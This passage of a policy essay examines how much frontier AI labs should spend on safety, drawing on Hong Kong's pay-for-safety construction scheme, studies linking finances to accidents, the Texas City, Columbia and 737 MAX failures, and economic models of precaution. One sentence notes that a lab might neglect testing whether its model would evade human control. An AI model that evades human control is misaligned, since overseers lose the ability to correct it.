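Hong Kong's government introduced its scheme in public works from 1995 onwards to stop builders from winning contracts by spending less on safety. Suppose two builders have the same costs except that one allows 2 units for safety and the other 0.5. They bid 101.5 and 100, and the one that spends less on safety wins. Under the scheme, the client fixes a price for each safety item in advance and puts the same items into every bid, so no builder can win by leaving them out. A lab that loses ground because its rivals spend less on safety has much the same problem as the losing builder.

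The Construction Industry Council (2012), an industry body that promotes the scheme, estimates that these items cost 0.5 to 2 percent of the total price on a typical site. Unlike the Chinese rates, this percentage has a clear origin, because the client decides what safety work the site needs and prices it. The council recommends reviewing the prices for each project according to its type, size and complexity.

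The items include an up-to-date safety plan, qualified safety officers, training, and regular safety meetings. Most of the money depends on a weekly site walk, during which representatives of the client and the builder look for dangers together and agree on a deadline for the builder to fix them. A builder who misses the deadline gets no payment for that week's walk. From the start of the scheme, builders who kept breaking the rules could also lose the right to bid for government work.

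Tying payment to weekly safety walks can be a strong incentive even when the total is small. Suppose a HK$1 billion contract sets aside 1.5 percent, or HK$15 million, for safety (the numbers are invented). If HK$6 million of that depends on 150 weekly walks, each walk is worth HK$40,000. A builder who puts off a HK$100,000 repair for three weeks past its deadline loses HK$120,000, more than the repair would have cost.

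A builder could still collect payments for meetings and paperwork while the site remained dangerous. The Housing Authority, which builds public housing and has used the scheme since 2000, has tried to prevent this. It tied part of the payment to safety audit scores and reduced the payment after a fatal accident. Deaths are a good measure because they are much harder to hide than minor injuries. In 2013 it added surprise inspections by independent inspectors.

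The Development Bureau (2018), which oversees public works, revised the scheme for all tenders issued from 20 April 2018. It simplified how builders claim for some items, including site training and short safety talks, by making each a lump sum.

The accident record is encouraging, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the scheme. According to the Development Bureau, the accident rate across public works contracts fell by 54 percent between 2016 and 2025. Most of that fall came between 2018 and 2019, when the rate dropped from 11.6 to 6.7. The 2018 revision applied only to new tenders, so many sites open in 2019 were probably still under older contracts. The scheme itself was already more than twenty years old. The Construction Industry Council attributes an earlier fall to a combination of incentives, commitment and partnership, which seems more plausible than crediting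 the payments alone.

### Lessons for writing a minimum

A closed list of eligible items makes relabeling harder, but Korea's experience suggests that it also discourages useful spending that nobody thought to list. The problem would be worse in AI safety, where the useful work changes much faster than on a building site. A regulator could keep the list closed but revise it every year, with a quick way to approve new items in between. China instead ends its list with a catch-all for "directly related" spending, which is easier to run but leaves inspectors to argue about what the phrase means.

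A separate account is useful under any of these systems because it lets an inspector compare what a firm owed, set aside and spent. But it doesn't make the firm spend the money. To do that, a rule like China's would need a higher minimum for yearly spending or a deadline for using the balance.

Payment on proof looks like the strongest of these tools, but it depends on a client who holds the money and can visit the site. A frontier lab pays for its own safety work, so someone else would have to hold the money before it could be withheld.

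Rates should vary with hazard, as they do for Chinese coal mines, and Kwon's findings are a good reason to also consider how long the danger lasts. A rate that falls with size makes sense when much of the cost of safety is fixed, as it probably is for a small chemical plant. But if the labs with the most compute also build the most dangerous models, such a rate would require the smallest share from them.

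## Whether more safety spending means fewer accidents

A minimum safety share is worth imposing only if the money prevents accidents. Comparing what companies spend on safety with how many accidents they have can be a very misleading way to test this.

Comparing companies' safety budgets with their accidents can mislead, because more dangerous companies have more reason to spend. Suppose that with no safety budget, an old refinery would have eight serious accidents in a decade and a modern one would have two. The old refinery spends $10 million a year on safety and the modern one spends $5 million, which halves the accidents at both. The old refinery then has four accidents and the modern one has one. Someone might conclude that safety spending is useless because the refinery with twice the budget had four times the accidents.

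Budgets also rise after accidents. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) describes an Alcoa plant that had three fatal accidents between 1971 and 1988. Alcoa spent $4 million on safety improvements there in 1988 alone.

The data are also poor, because companies don't generally track what they spend on safety, Cohn and Wardlaw report. One of the few figures they could quote came from the drilling company Patterson-UTI, which estimated that it spent $150 million on training and safety improvements from 2001 to 2010. That was 7 percent of its income, or 32 percent of its selling and administrative costs. So researchers mostly study whether companies have more accidents when money is short, which is easier to measure.

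### Accidents when money is short

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, a measure of profit. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with an accident rate 7.4 percent lower the following year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

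This estimate falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. But the estimate was larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which makes it less likely that the link exists only because good managers produce both profits and safety. The link was strongest at the smaller airlines, and there was no clear effect at the largest. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the regulator may watch them more closely.

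Cohn and Wardlaw studied workplace injuries at 2,251 US companies from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points as a share of its assets, injuries the next year were 5.6 percent higher, and injuries that kept someone off work were 6.5 percent higher. Debt in later years didn't predict injuries, which is some evidence that the injuries weren't causing the debt.

They also looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad; the credit crisis of 2007 and 2008, which hurt companies whose loans happened to fall due then; and swings in the oil price, which changed how much cash oil companies had for their other businesses. They estimate that a fairly large increase in cash flow (one standard deviation) lowers injuries by 8.4 to 11.9 percent. The oil test includes only 19 companies, but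 three unrelated events are unlikely to all bias the results in the same direction.

When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its creditors gain more power over it. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that creditors in this position pressed for lower costs, and that workplace safety got worse.

Filer and Golbe, however, found in 2003 that companies with more debt had *fewer* safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small, and that a company can cut safety in ways that injure people without breaking a rule. Their reply seems reasonable, though it also shows how much the answer can depend on what researchers count.

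These studies show that accidents tend to increase when money is short, but none of them measures safety spending. Lower safety spending is the most likely explanation, though tired staff or rushed work could explain part of the increase.

### Pressure to produce

More money doesn't always make a workplace safer. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) studied US metal mines, whose income rises and falls with world prices. When prices rose, injuries and violations of safety rules increased substantially. Higher prices bring in money, but they also mean a mine loses more income when it stops a machine for repairs. Extra cash reduced injuries when it came without a rise in the value of the mine's output.

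Money seems to help prevent accidents, but the pressure to produce can outweigh that benefit. A frontier lab with fast-growing revenue and too few chips may be more like a mine during a price boom than a struggling airline.

Financial targets can create similar pressure. *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, from BYU News, describes Madsen's research on 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target, and each 10 percent deviation above or below the target was associated with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident. The Pump Handle, a public health blog, reports that Caskey and Ozel found a similar pattern in workplace injuries. Companies that just met or slightly beat analysts' forecasts had higher injury rates than those that beat them comfortably or missed them completely.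 A manager slightly short of a target can reach it by putting off some maintenance, but one who is far short can't.

Madsen's result is hard to reconcile with Rose's finding that the least profitable airlines had the most accidents. The two studies cover different periods and airlines, and nobody has fully explained why their results differ. Both give a reason to watch for cuts, but at different companies.

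Nuclear power is a counterexample, because reactor owners came under more pressure to make a profit and safety didn't visibly suffer. Around 2000, US utilities with regulated prices sold about half the country's reactors to companies that had to compete in electricity markets. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared emergency events, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure at the reactors that were sold and those that weren't, before and after the sales. Safety improved at the reactors that were sold, and their output rose.

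The improvement may be smaller than it first looked. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrects several problems with the data and methods in this research and finds a much weaker effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect is statistically insignificant when 2008 and 2009 are excluded. The sales probably didn't harm everyday safety, but there is little reason to think they improved it.

Hausman's explanation is that a reactor in a competitive market loses a lot of money whenever it stops, so its owner has a strong reason to prevent problems that cause long shutdowns. This incentive depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Hausman warns that the result might not hold under weaker regulation or at a plant about to close, and that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe.

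Outside scrutiny also seems to matter. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) compares how long US regulators took to review reactors' operating licenses with how often those reactors later reported safety events. Reactors whose reviews took 10 percent longer reported about 4 percent fewer events. The reactors may have differed in other ways, but the relationship held under many statistical controls.

### The wrong hazard at Texas City

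On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid shot out of an outdated stack that had no flare to burn it off safely, and its vapor exploded.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the official investigation report, concludes that years of cost-cutting by BP and the refinery's previous owner, Amoco, had left the refinery vulnerable. Maintenance spending fell 41 percent between 1992 and 1999. BP ordered the refinery to cut costs by 25 percent in 1999 and by another 25 percent for 2005, though its manager got less than half of the second cut reversed. The central training department shrank from 28 people to eight.

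BP disagreed about the role of money. A company spokesman said its own investigation had not identified budget decisions as a critical factor or immediate cause, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*. But budgets are rarely the immediate cause of an explosion, and an internal BP analysis in 2002 had already linked the refinery's poor condition to a decade of lower maintenance spending.

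A large maintenance budget can be a symptom of neglect, because neglected pipes eventually require more spending. The refinery's maintenance spending rose by 33 percent in 2003 and 2004, and an industry comparison at the time showed it spending more than others of similar size and complexity. Its managers even set a goal of cutting maintenance to close the gap. But much of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns, and the same comparison ranked the refinery 79th out of 82 in the United States for how much of the time its equipment was available.

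BP also focused too much on personal safety, such as preventing falls and vehicle accidents, and too little on process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases. It had greatly expanded the budget of a program in which staff observed how people worked. Staff made 48,000 of these observations in 2004, but the program rarely looked at equipment or management decisions.

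BP judged safety at the refinery by its injury rate, which in July 2004 was the best the refinery had ever reported. But the rate didn't include deaths, and three workers died there that year. Leaks and other releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The staff bonus plan weighted costs at 50 percent and safety at 10 percent, and its only safety measure was the injury rate. The refinery stopped counting completed process-safety tasks toward bonuses in 2003, and the completion rate fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004.

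The money spent on watching how people worked was safety spending, and it may well have prevented some injuries, but it couldn't stop a tower from overflowing. A lab could make the same mistake by spending heavily to keep its chatbot from giving offensive answers while doing little to find out whether the model would evade human control.

### Safety staff without independence at NASA

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on 1 February 2003, killing its seven crew members. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the shuttle program's budget had lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade. The program's workforce had fallen from about 30,000 in 1993 to about 17,500 in 2002, and NASA had rejected or postponed nearly every proposed safety upgrade.

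The shuttle's flight record was weak evidence that it was safe, although the cuts seemed to do no harm for a long time. After the Challenger disaster of 1986, the shuttle flew 87 missions without losing a crew, and in 2001 a NASA official told Congress that risk had fallen by more than a factor of five. But if each flight had a 2 percent chance of disaster, 87 safe flights in a row would still happen about one time in six (0.98^87 = 0.17).

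The board also found problems that a larger budget would not have fixed by itself. NASA wanted to deliver the Node 2 module to the International Space Station by a certain date, and each shuttle delay held up the station. The board called this deadline artificial. Under schedule pressure and with fewer resources, managers and engineers gradually came to accept foam strikes as normal.

NASA's safety staff were in a weak position to object. In 1990 the US General Accounting Office warned that safety offices at NASA's field centers got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. NASA never centralized the funding, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same problem in 2003. The share of a program's budget spent on safety doesn't show who controls that money. If the program's managers control it, a safety office that delays a launch annoys the people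 who decide its budget.

During the space shuttle Columbia's last flight, engineers asked for pictures of the possible damage, and managers turned them down. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures they needed. The board that investigated the accident thought managers should have required proof that the shuttle was safe instead.

In 2002, a task force had pointed out that NASA had no truly independent safety group with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission. It proposed giving such a group one of three "keys" to a launch, so the group could stop the launch by refusing to turn its key. The board didn't consider this perfect, but it wanted an independent group that could stop launch preparations or step in during a flight. Warwick reported that the board also recommended an independent engineering authority.

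### Who could stop the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The software did what Boeing had designed it to do, so more testing against the specification would not have revealed the flaw. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and react within about four seconds.

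The US House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and had considered the outcome catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that had to certify the aircraft.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. They were supposed to represent the regulator, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of those who answered said they had experienced undue pressure. Some of the employees doing this work knew about the simulator result and didn't report it to the FAA. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected.

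Boeing also had a strong commercial reason to avoid extra pilot training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for the new model. An engineer who insisted on telling pilots more about the software would have put that money at risk.

In December 2020, Congress changed who had authority over the employees who act for the FAA. The law requires the FAA to approve these employees and forbids their supervisors to interfere with that work. Without these changes, doubling the certification budget might have paid for twice as many people in the same position.

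### Cuts as a warning and high shares as evidence

A cut to safety under financial pressure is a good reason to investigate. For ordinary accidents the effects are fairly modest, roughly 5 to 12 percent for the changes in finances studied by Rose and by Cohn and Wardlaw. Catastrophes are too rare for this kind of statistical study. Texas City and Columbia both followed years of cuts, but official investigators study organizations that have had a disaster. Many others may have cut just as deeply and avoided one, because they were lucky or because they cut things that didn't matter. The two cases therefore don't show how likely a cut is to end in catastrophe.

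Safety's share of a lab's compute can fall just because the lab has bought more compute for customers. It is much more worrying if a lab misses a revenue target and takes away a quarter of the safety team's chips, even if it cuts everything else by a quarter too and the share stays the same. So someone monitoring a lab should track the amount of safety work as well as the share, and ask why either has changed.

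A high share is much weaker evidence that a lab is safe. Texas City spent more on maintenance than similar refineries and still had some of the least reliable equipment in the country. A high share would be more convincing from a lab whose safety staff can stop a training run or a release, and whose product managers don't control the safety team's budget or pay. It would also help to know how much of the money goes to reducing the hazards that could cause a catastrophe.

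The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that regulators require refineries and chemical plants to evaluate how budget cuts, mergers and reorganizations would affect safety. A lab could do the same before it shrinks or reorganizes a safety team, by listing the projects it would stop and the risks nobody would then be studying. This would take very little work and give outsiders information that the safety share leaves out.

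## The economics of how much precaution to buy

A safety program can work as planned and still cost more than the harm it prevents. Economists usually recommend spending on precaution until one more dollar would prevent only one dollar of expected loss (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability). This rule gives an amount of money rather than a share of a budget, and applying it to AI requires numbers that nobody has.

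### From a sunken barge to a general rule

The best-known early version of the rule comes from a lawsuit. On 4 January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour, broke loose from a New York pier along with five others. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and the barge sank. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had left the previous afternoon and nobody knew it was leaking.

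In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit had to decide whether the owner of a barge that broke loose and sank was partly to blame. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (P), the injury it would cause if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who fails to take the precautions is liable if B is less than P times L. Hand didn't put numbers into this formula. The court held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight, and made the owner bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

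Hand's formula compares the whole cost of a precaution with the whole expected loss. That suits a yes-or-no question, such as whether to keep someone aboard, but a safety budget can be any size. *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (Brown, 1973) turned the formula into a mathematical model in which people choose how much care to take. The useful comparison is then between the cost of a little more care and the expected loss it prevents.

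Let x be spending on precaution, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and L the loss. The total cost to society is x + p(x)L. If precaution has diminishing returns, this total is lowest where

−p′(x)L = 1

Here p′(x) is the change in probability from one more unit of spending. It is negative because spending lowers the probability, so the minus sign makes the left side positive. The left side is the marginal benefit, the expected loss that the last unit prevents, and the right side is that unit's cost. If even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss, the best amount to spend is zero.

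### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab that spends nothing on safety has a 2 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster in the next year. The expected loss is $20 billion. Suppose also that each $1 billion of safety spending cuts the remaining probability of disaster by about 39 percent. The probability after spending x is then p(x) = p₀e^(−kx), where p₀ is 2 percent and k, which measures how effective the spending is, equals 0.5 per $1 billion.

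Putting this function into the rule gives

x* = ln(k p₀ L) / k

as long as k p₀ L is greater than 1, and zero otherwise. With money in billions, k p₀ L is 0.5 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 10, so x* is ln(10)/0.5, or $4.6 billion. That spending cuts the chance of disaster to 0.2 percent and the expected loss to $2 billion. If the lab's whole budget is $40 billion, its best safety share is 11.5 percent.

Read literally, Hand's formula would require a $15 billion program because it costs less than the $20 billion expected loss. But the last $10.4 billion spent would prevent less than $2 billion of expected loss.

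The table shows how the answer changes with the size of the loss and the effectiveness of the spending. The percentages are shares of the $40 billion budget.

| Remaining danger that $1 billion removes | k | Best spending for a $1 trillion loss | Best spending for a $10 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 2 | $1.8 billion (4.6%) | $3.0 billion (7.5%) |
| 39% | 0.5 | $4.6 billion (11.5%) | $9.2 billion (23%) |
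| 10% | 0.1 | $6.9 billion (17%) | $30 billion (75%) |
| 5% | 0.05 | Nothing | $46 billion (115%) |

When k is 0.5, a loss ten times as large only doubles the best spending, because each extra billion dollars prevents less than the one before. For a $1 trillion loss, the best share first rises as safety work becomes less effective, since the lab needs more of it, and then falls to zero. The best share is about zero at a k of 0.05, because the first dollar prevents almost exactly one dollar of expected loss and every later dollar prevents less.

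A lab that spends nothing on precaution in that last case still imposes an expected loss of $20 billion, which raises the question of whether it should build the model at all. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, separated this question from how much care to take. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) showed that a company that pays only for harm it causes through carelessness will do too much of a dangerous activity, because it ignores the harm that remains when it is careful. Making the company pay for all the harm it causes removes this problem.

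Suppose a new model would earn the lab $5 billion before safety costs. After spending $4.6 billion on safety, the lab makes $0.4 billion, and the expected harm to others is $2 billion. The lab releases the model if it is liable only for carelessness, but not if it is liable for all harm. Unless customers gain at least $1.6 billion more than they pay, society is better off without the model, even though the lab spends exactly the right share on safety.

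### Why no fixed share follows

The best amount to spend on safety depends on the danger, the size of the loss and what the money can achieve. The lab's total budget affects only what share that amount represents. If the lab doubles its budget to $80 billion by buying chips to serve customers, and the danger stays the same, the best amount is still $4.6 billion, but the best share falls to 5.8 percent.

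A bigger lab may well be more dangerous, but even if the expected loss doubles along with the budget, the best level of safety spending rises only to $6.0 billion, or 7.5 percent of the budget. For the share to stay at 11.5 percent, the expected loss must double and k must halve, so that it takes twice as much money to remove the same fraction of the danger. That could be roughly true of some safety work, such as checking the actions of twice as many AI agents. It is much less likely for research, since a lab doesn't have to discover the same thing twice.

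We can also run the formula backwards to see what someone who proposes a third must believe. A third of $40 billion is $13.3 billion. With a 2 percent chance of disaster, that is the right amount for a loss of about $79 trillion if k is 0.5, or $1.9 trillion if k is 0.1. Neither combination is absurd, so the rule doesn't refute the one-third proposal, but anyone who defends it should say how large a loss they have in mind and how much they think the money would reduce the danger.

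### The 37 percent limit

Economists have found one percentage that looks like support for devoting a third of a lab's effort to safety. In the worked example, the best spending as a fraction of the expected loss is ln(m)/m, where m = k p₀ L. This fraction reaches its maximum of 1/e, or about 37 percent, when m equals e (about 2.72). The lab should therefore never spend more than 37 percent of the expected loss, however effective the spending is.

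Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, proved the same limit for two broad classes of function describing how a company's security spending lowers the chance of a successful attack. They stress that 37 percent is a maximum; the limit is 25 percent for one group of functions, and the best amount is usually lower still. They also found that a company may do best to leave its most vulnerable information unprotected. In an example with a potential loss of $400,000, the company should spend nothing if an attack has less than about a 10 percent chance of succeeding, because the information is already fairly safe. It should also spend nothing if the chance is more than about 70 percent, because protecting the information costs too much.

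The limit holds more widely than they proved. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, showed that it applies whenever each extra dollar removes at most the same percentage of the remaining danger as the dollar before. That condition is plausible if a company can choose among independent protections and buys the best value first.

The 37 percent limit is a share of the expected loss, so the percentage of the lab's budget it represents depends on how large that loss is. In the worked example, the limit is $7.4 billion, or 18 percent of the budget. If the expected loss were $1 billion, the limit would be $370 million, less than 1 percent of the budget. If the expected loss were $200 billion, the limit would be $74 billion, nearly twice the budget.

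The limit also fails for some kinds of safety work. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, kept Gordon and Loeb's assumptions and built cases where the best spending is close to 50 percent of the expected loss. If one technical condition is relaxed, the best spending can come close to 100 percent. In these cases, enough money removes all or nearly all of the danger. For example, a lab might be able to eliminate a $20 billion expected loss by spending $19 billion, with each billion removing an equal share of the loss. Each billion would then prevent about $1.05 billion of loss, so the lab should spend all $19 billion.

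Start-up costs can also push the best level of spending above the limit, as Gordon and Loeb acknowledge. Suppose the lab in the worked example must first spend $5 billion on staff and equipment that prevent nothing by themselves. The best total is then $9.6 billion, or 48 percent of the expected loss, and is still well worth paying. AI safety could easily have costs like this if half a solution to a problem prevents very little.

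Gordon and Loeb also exclude "circumstances where a loss could be catastrophic" from their model. Their 37 percent figure therefore can't be used as a ceiling on what a lab should spend to prevent a catastrophe, still less as evidence that it should spend a third of its budget on safety.

### Losses larger than the company

The worked example uses society's loss, but a company can't lose more than it is worth. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that because of this limit, a company will take too little care even if it is liable for all the harm it causes.

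In the formula, the company's assets replace L. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion and the company has $500 billion, it spends $3.2 billion on safety instead of $4.6 billion. With $200 billion it spends $1.4 billion, and with $100 billion it spends nothing, although the danger to everyone else is the same in each case.

Liability for carelessness can work better here, because a company that takes the care a court requires owes nothing. Suppose a court would treat $4.6 billion as enough. The company with $200 billion would still rather spend $1.4 billion and face an expected payout of $2 billion, for an expected total of $3.4 billion. But a company with more than about $370 billion would save money by spending $4.6 billion. This depends on the court knowing that $4.6 billion is the right amount, which is hard to expect when the labs themselves don't know.

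The shortfall is worse when precautions also benefit others. Lelarge found that owners of computers that can infect one another always spend too little on security, because part of the benefit goes to everyone else on the network. A lab whose rivals can copy its safety research is in a similar position, and no amount of assets would fix that.

### Insuring a loss and preventing it

Governments can reduce the asset problem by making companies hold more money or buy liability insurance. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2005) found that such requirements can improve companies' decisions, though they may keep out small companies whose work would be worthwhile. Compulsory insurance tends to make a company more careful if insurers can see how careful it is, and less careful if they can't.

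If an insurer could see the safety spending of the lab in the worked example and charged only the expected loss, the premium would be $20 billion if the lab spent nothing on safety and $2 billion if it spent $4.6 billion. The lab would choose to spend the $4.6 billion. If the insurer can't see the spending, the premium is the same either way, and the lab saves $4.6 billion by spending nothing on safety. An insurer that expects this charges $20 billion.

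Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker reached a similar conclusion in a 1972 paper, which the blog Healthcare Economist summarizes. They distinguished three ways to handle a risk: make the loss less likely, make it smaller, or buy insurance that pays afterward. For a lab, testing a model before release makes a disaster less likely, and being able to shut down every copy quickly makes it smaller. Insurance pays the victims but doesn't make the disaster smaller.

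Preventing a disaster and limiting its damage affect each other's value. If a $1 trillion disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening, a system that would halve the damage is worth $10 billion. Once prevention has cut the chance to 0.2 percent, the same system is worth $1 billion. A lab should therefore plan the two together.

Insurance premiums shouldn't count toward a lab's safety share. China allows companies to buy liability insurance with their safety funds, and a lab allowed to do the same could raise its safety share by buying a policy, without making a disaster less likely.

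Insurance also has a limit, since no private insurer could pay a $1 trillion claim. Governments have dealt with this for nuclear power by capping liability. The UK government's *Nuclear third party liability for advanced nuclear technologies* describes treaties under which a plant's operator must be able to provide financial cover up to a fixed limit. This guarantees victims some money, but an operator that owes nothing beyond the limit has the same reason to underspend on precaution as a company with too few assets.

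### Gross disproportion in British law

British law requires more precaution than the economists' rule does. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since *Edwards v. National Coal Board* in 1949, courts have allowed an employer to leave out a practicable precaution only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Neither the courts nor the workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has set a formula for "grossly". But HSE gives rules of thumb, which go back to a 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant. A precaution may cost up to three times its benefit when the risk is to workers. When the risk is to the public, the limit is two times the benefit for low risks and ten times for high ones.

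In the worked example, a factor of this kind has the same effect as multiplying the loss by that factor. A factor of two raises the lab's required spending from $4.6 billion to $6.0 billion, and a factor of ten raises it to $9.2 billion, or 23 percent of the budget. The factor makes a much bigger difference when safety work is less effective. With a $1 trillion loss and a k of 0.05, the lab would spend nothing under the economists' rule, but a factor of two would raise its required spending to $13.9 billion, or 35 percent of the budget.

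The nuclear regulator's guide for its inspectors, ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* ("as low as reasonably practicable"), shows how the test works in practice. Inspectors mainly ask what more the operator could do and why it shouldn't do it. Cost-benefit calculations can support the answer but can't be the whole answer. Inspectors ignore whether the operator can afford a precaution, so a small operator must meet the same standard as a large one. This is hard to reconcile with setting safety spending at a fixed share of a budget, which would require a company with a smaller budget to spend less on the same danger.

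The operator may count lost profit as part of a precaution's cost. A two-week pause in training like OpenAI's would then count as a sacrifice for safety.

For familiar hazards, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation mostly accepts established good practice and doesn't require a detailed calculation. When a hazard is new or unusual, good practice is only a starting point. A frontier lab would often face such hazards, and would then have to defend its decisions from first principles.

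The case for requiring more than a dollar of precaution per dollar of benefit is that estimates of rare accidents are unreliable, and the people who would be hurt are usually not the ones who save money by skipping the precaution. But requiring ten dollars per dollar of benefit can direct money to small benefits when it would do far more good elsewhere. A senior British judge has called the test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", according to the law firm Burges Salmon. In November 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended replacing it with a test of what is proportionate.

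The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) promised instead to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, and aimed to do so by the end of the year. It also criticised the nuclear industry for becoming too cautious. Regulators' target for the public's radiation dose from a nuclear site is 0.02 millisieverts a year, less than 1 percent of what the average person in Britain receives from all sources. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported in September that there had been significant progress on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations.

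### Losses that nobody can price or repeat

All these rules require an estimate of the loss, but the value US regulators put on preventing one death is not much use for estimating the loss from human extinction. That value is roughly $13 million, based on what people will pay or accept for small changes in risk. Multiplying it by eight billion people gives more than $100,000 trillion, which is hundreds of times the world's yearly output. But someone who wants an extra $1,300 to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would not accept certain death for $13 million.

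Even so, putting that figure into the worked example gives a finite answer. If k is 0.5, the lab should spend about $28 billion, or 69 percent of its budget. But this assumes that each extra billion keeps removing 39 percent of the remaining danger until the probability has fallen from 2 percent to about 2 in 100 million. That assumption is not believable for AI safety research or for most other things.

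Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that limited data can't rule out extreme outcomes, so their probability may fall only slowly as they get worse. Economists call this a fat tail. He also assumed, as many economic models do, that losing another dollar hurts more the poorer people are, with no upper limit. Together, these assumptions can make the expected harm infinite, which would imply that society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the danger even slightly.

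For example, suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion loss, a 0.1 percent chance of a $10 trillion loss, a 0.01 percent chance of a $100 trillion loss, and so on. Each adds $10 billion to the expected loss, so the total depends entirely on where the list stops. Now suppose each tenfold larger loss is one twentieth as likely as the one before, instead of one tenth. The additions become $10 billion, $5 billion, $2.5 billion and so on, and the total never exceeds $20 billion. For disasters that have never happened, we cannot determine from data which pattern is right.

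William Nordhaus, another economist who studied climate change, replied in 2011 that the infinite result needs both assumptions in a strong form. He also pointed out that if any chance of ruin justified unlimited spending, society would have to spend without limit on even a minute chance of a deadly asteroid. Robert Pindyck argued the same year that the result disappears once the harm has some upper limit, however large, and that a thin tail can then justify as much precaution as a fat one. Pindyck and Ian Martin showed in 2015 that society can't judge catastrophes one at a time, since a society that would give up a third of its income to avoid each of four disasters can't pay to avoid them all.

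These replies are convincing against unlimited spending, but they don't refute Weitzman's more modest point that the worst cases can dominate the calculation and that the answer depends largely on what the economist assumes about them. Anyone who models an AI catastrophe has to make such assumptions too.

A catastrophe that can happen only once raises a further difficulty, because humanity would have no average to rely on and might get no second chance. An airline with millions of flights can expect its losses to come out close to the average, and it can learn from each accident whether its precautions work. One response is to spend more than the rule recommends, as Gordon and Loeb expect companies that dislike risk to do. But Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed in 1985 that disliking risk doesn't always justify spending more, because prevention can fail, and then a company has lost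 the money it spent as well as everything the accident destroyed.

An alternative is to set a maximum probability of disaster and find the cheapest way to stay below it. ONR combines this approach with its test of gross disproportion. It can judge a risk unacceptable even when the operator has done everything reasonably practicable, and it then expects the operator to stop unless there is no safer alternative. Choosing the maximum is a political judgment, and checking that a lab meets it would be very hard, but this approach doesn't require putting a price on human extinction.

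Suppose a regulator allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster a year. With a k of 0.5, the lab in the worked example would need to spend $10.6 billion on safety, or 26 percent of its budget. If k were 0.05, it would need to spend $106 billion, more than two and a half times its budget, so it would have to stop. Under the economists' rule, with the same $1 trillion loss, the lab with a k of 0.05 would spend nothing on safety, and it would stop only if a separate decision found that the model wasn't worth building.

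## Models of spending against an AI catastrophe

Applying the marginal rule requires a probability of disaster, a value for what would be lost and an estimate of what safety spending achieves. Several economists have put numbers on all three for AI, though these are mostly guesses. Charles Jones of Stanford calculates what share of national income to spend on safety, and Li Gan calculates how one lab should divide its compute. Others have modeled labs racing one another.

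### A share of national income

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins by comparing AI risk to Covid-19. The disease carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, and Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response, mostly by cutting back on economic activity. Many experts think advanced AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade. Jones doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount, but the response to Covid-19 shows that people will give up a lot to avoid a small chance of death.

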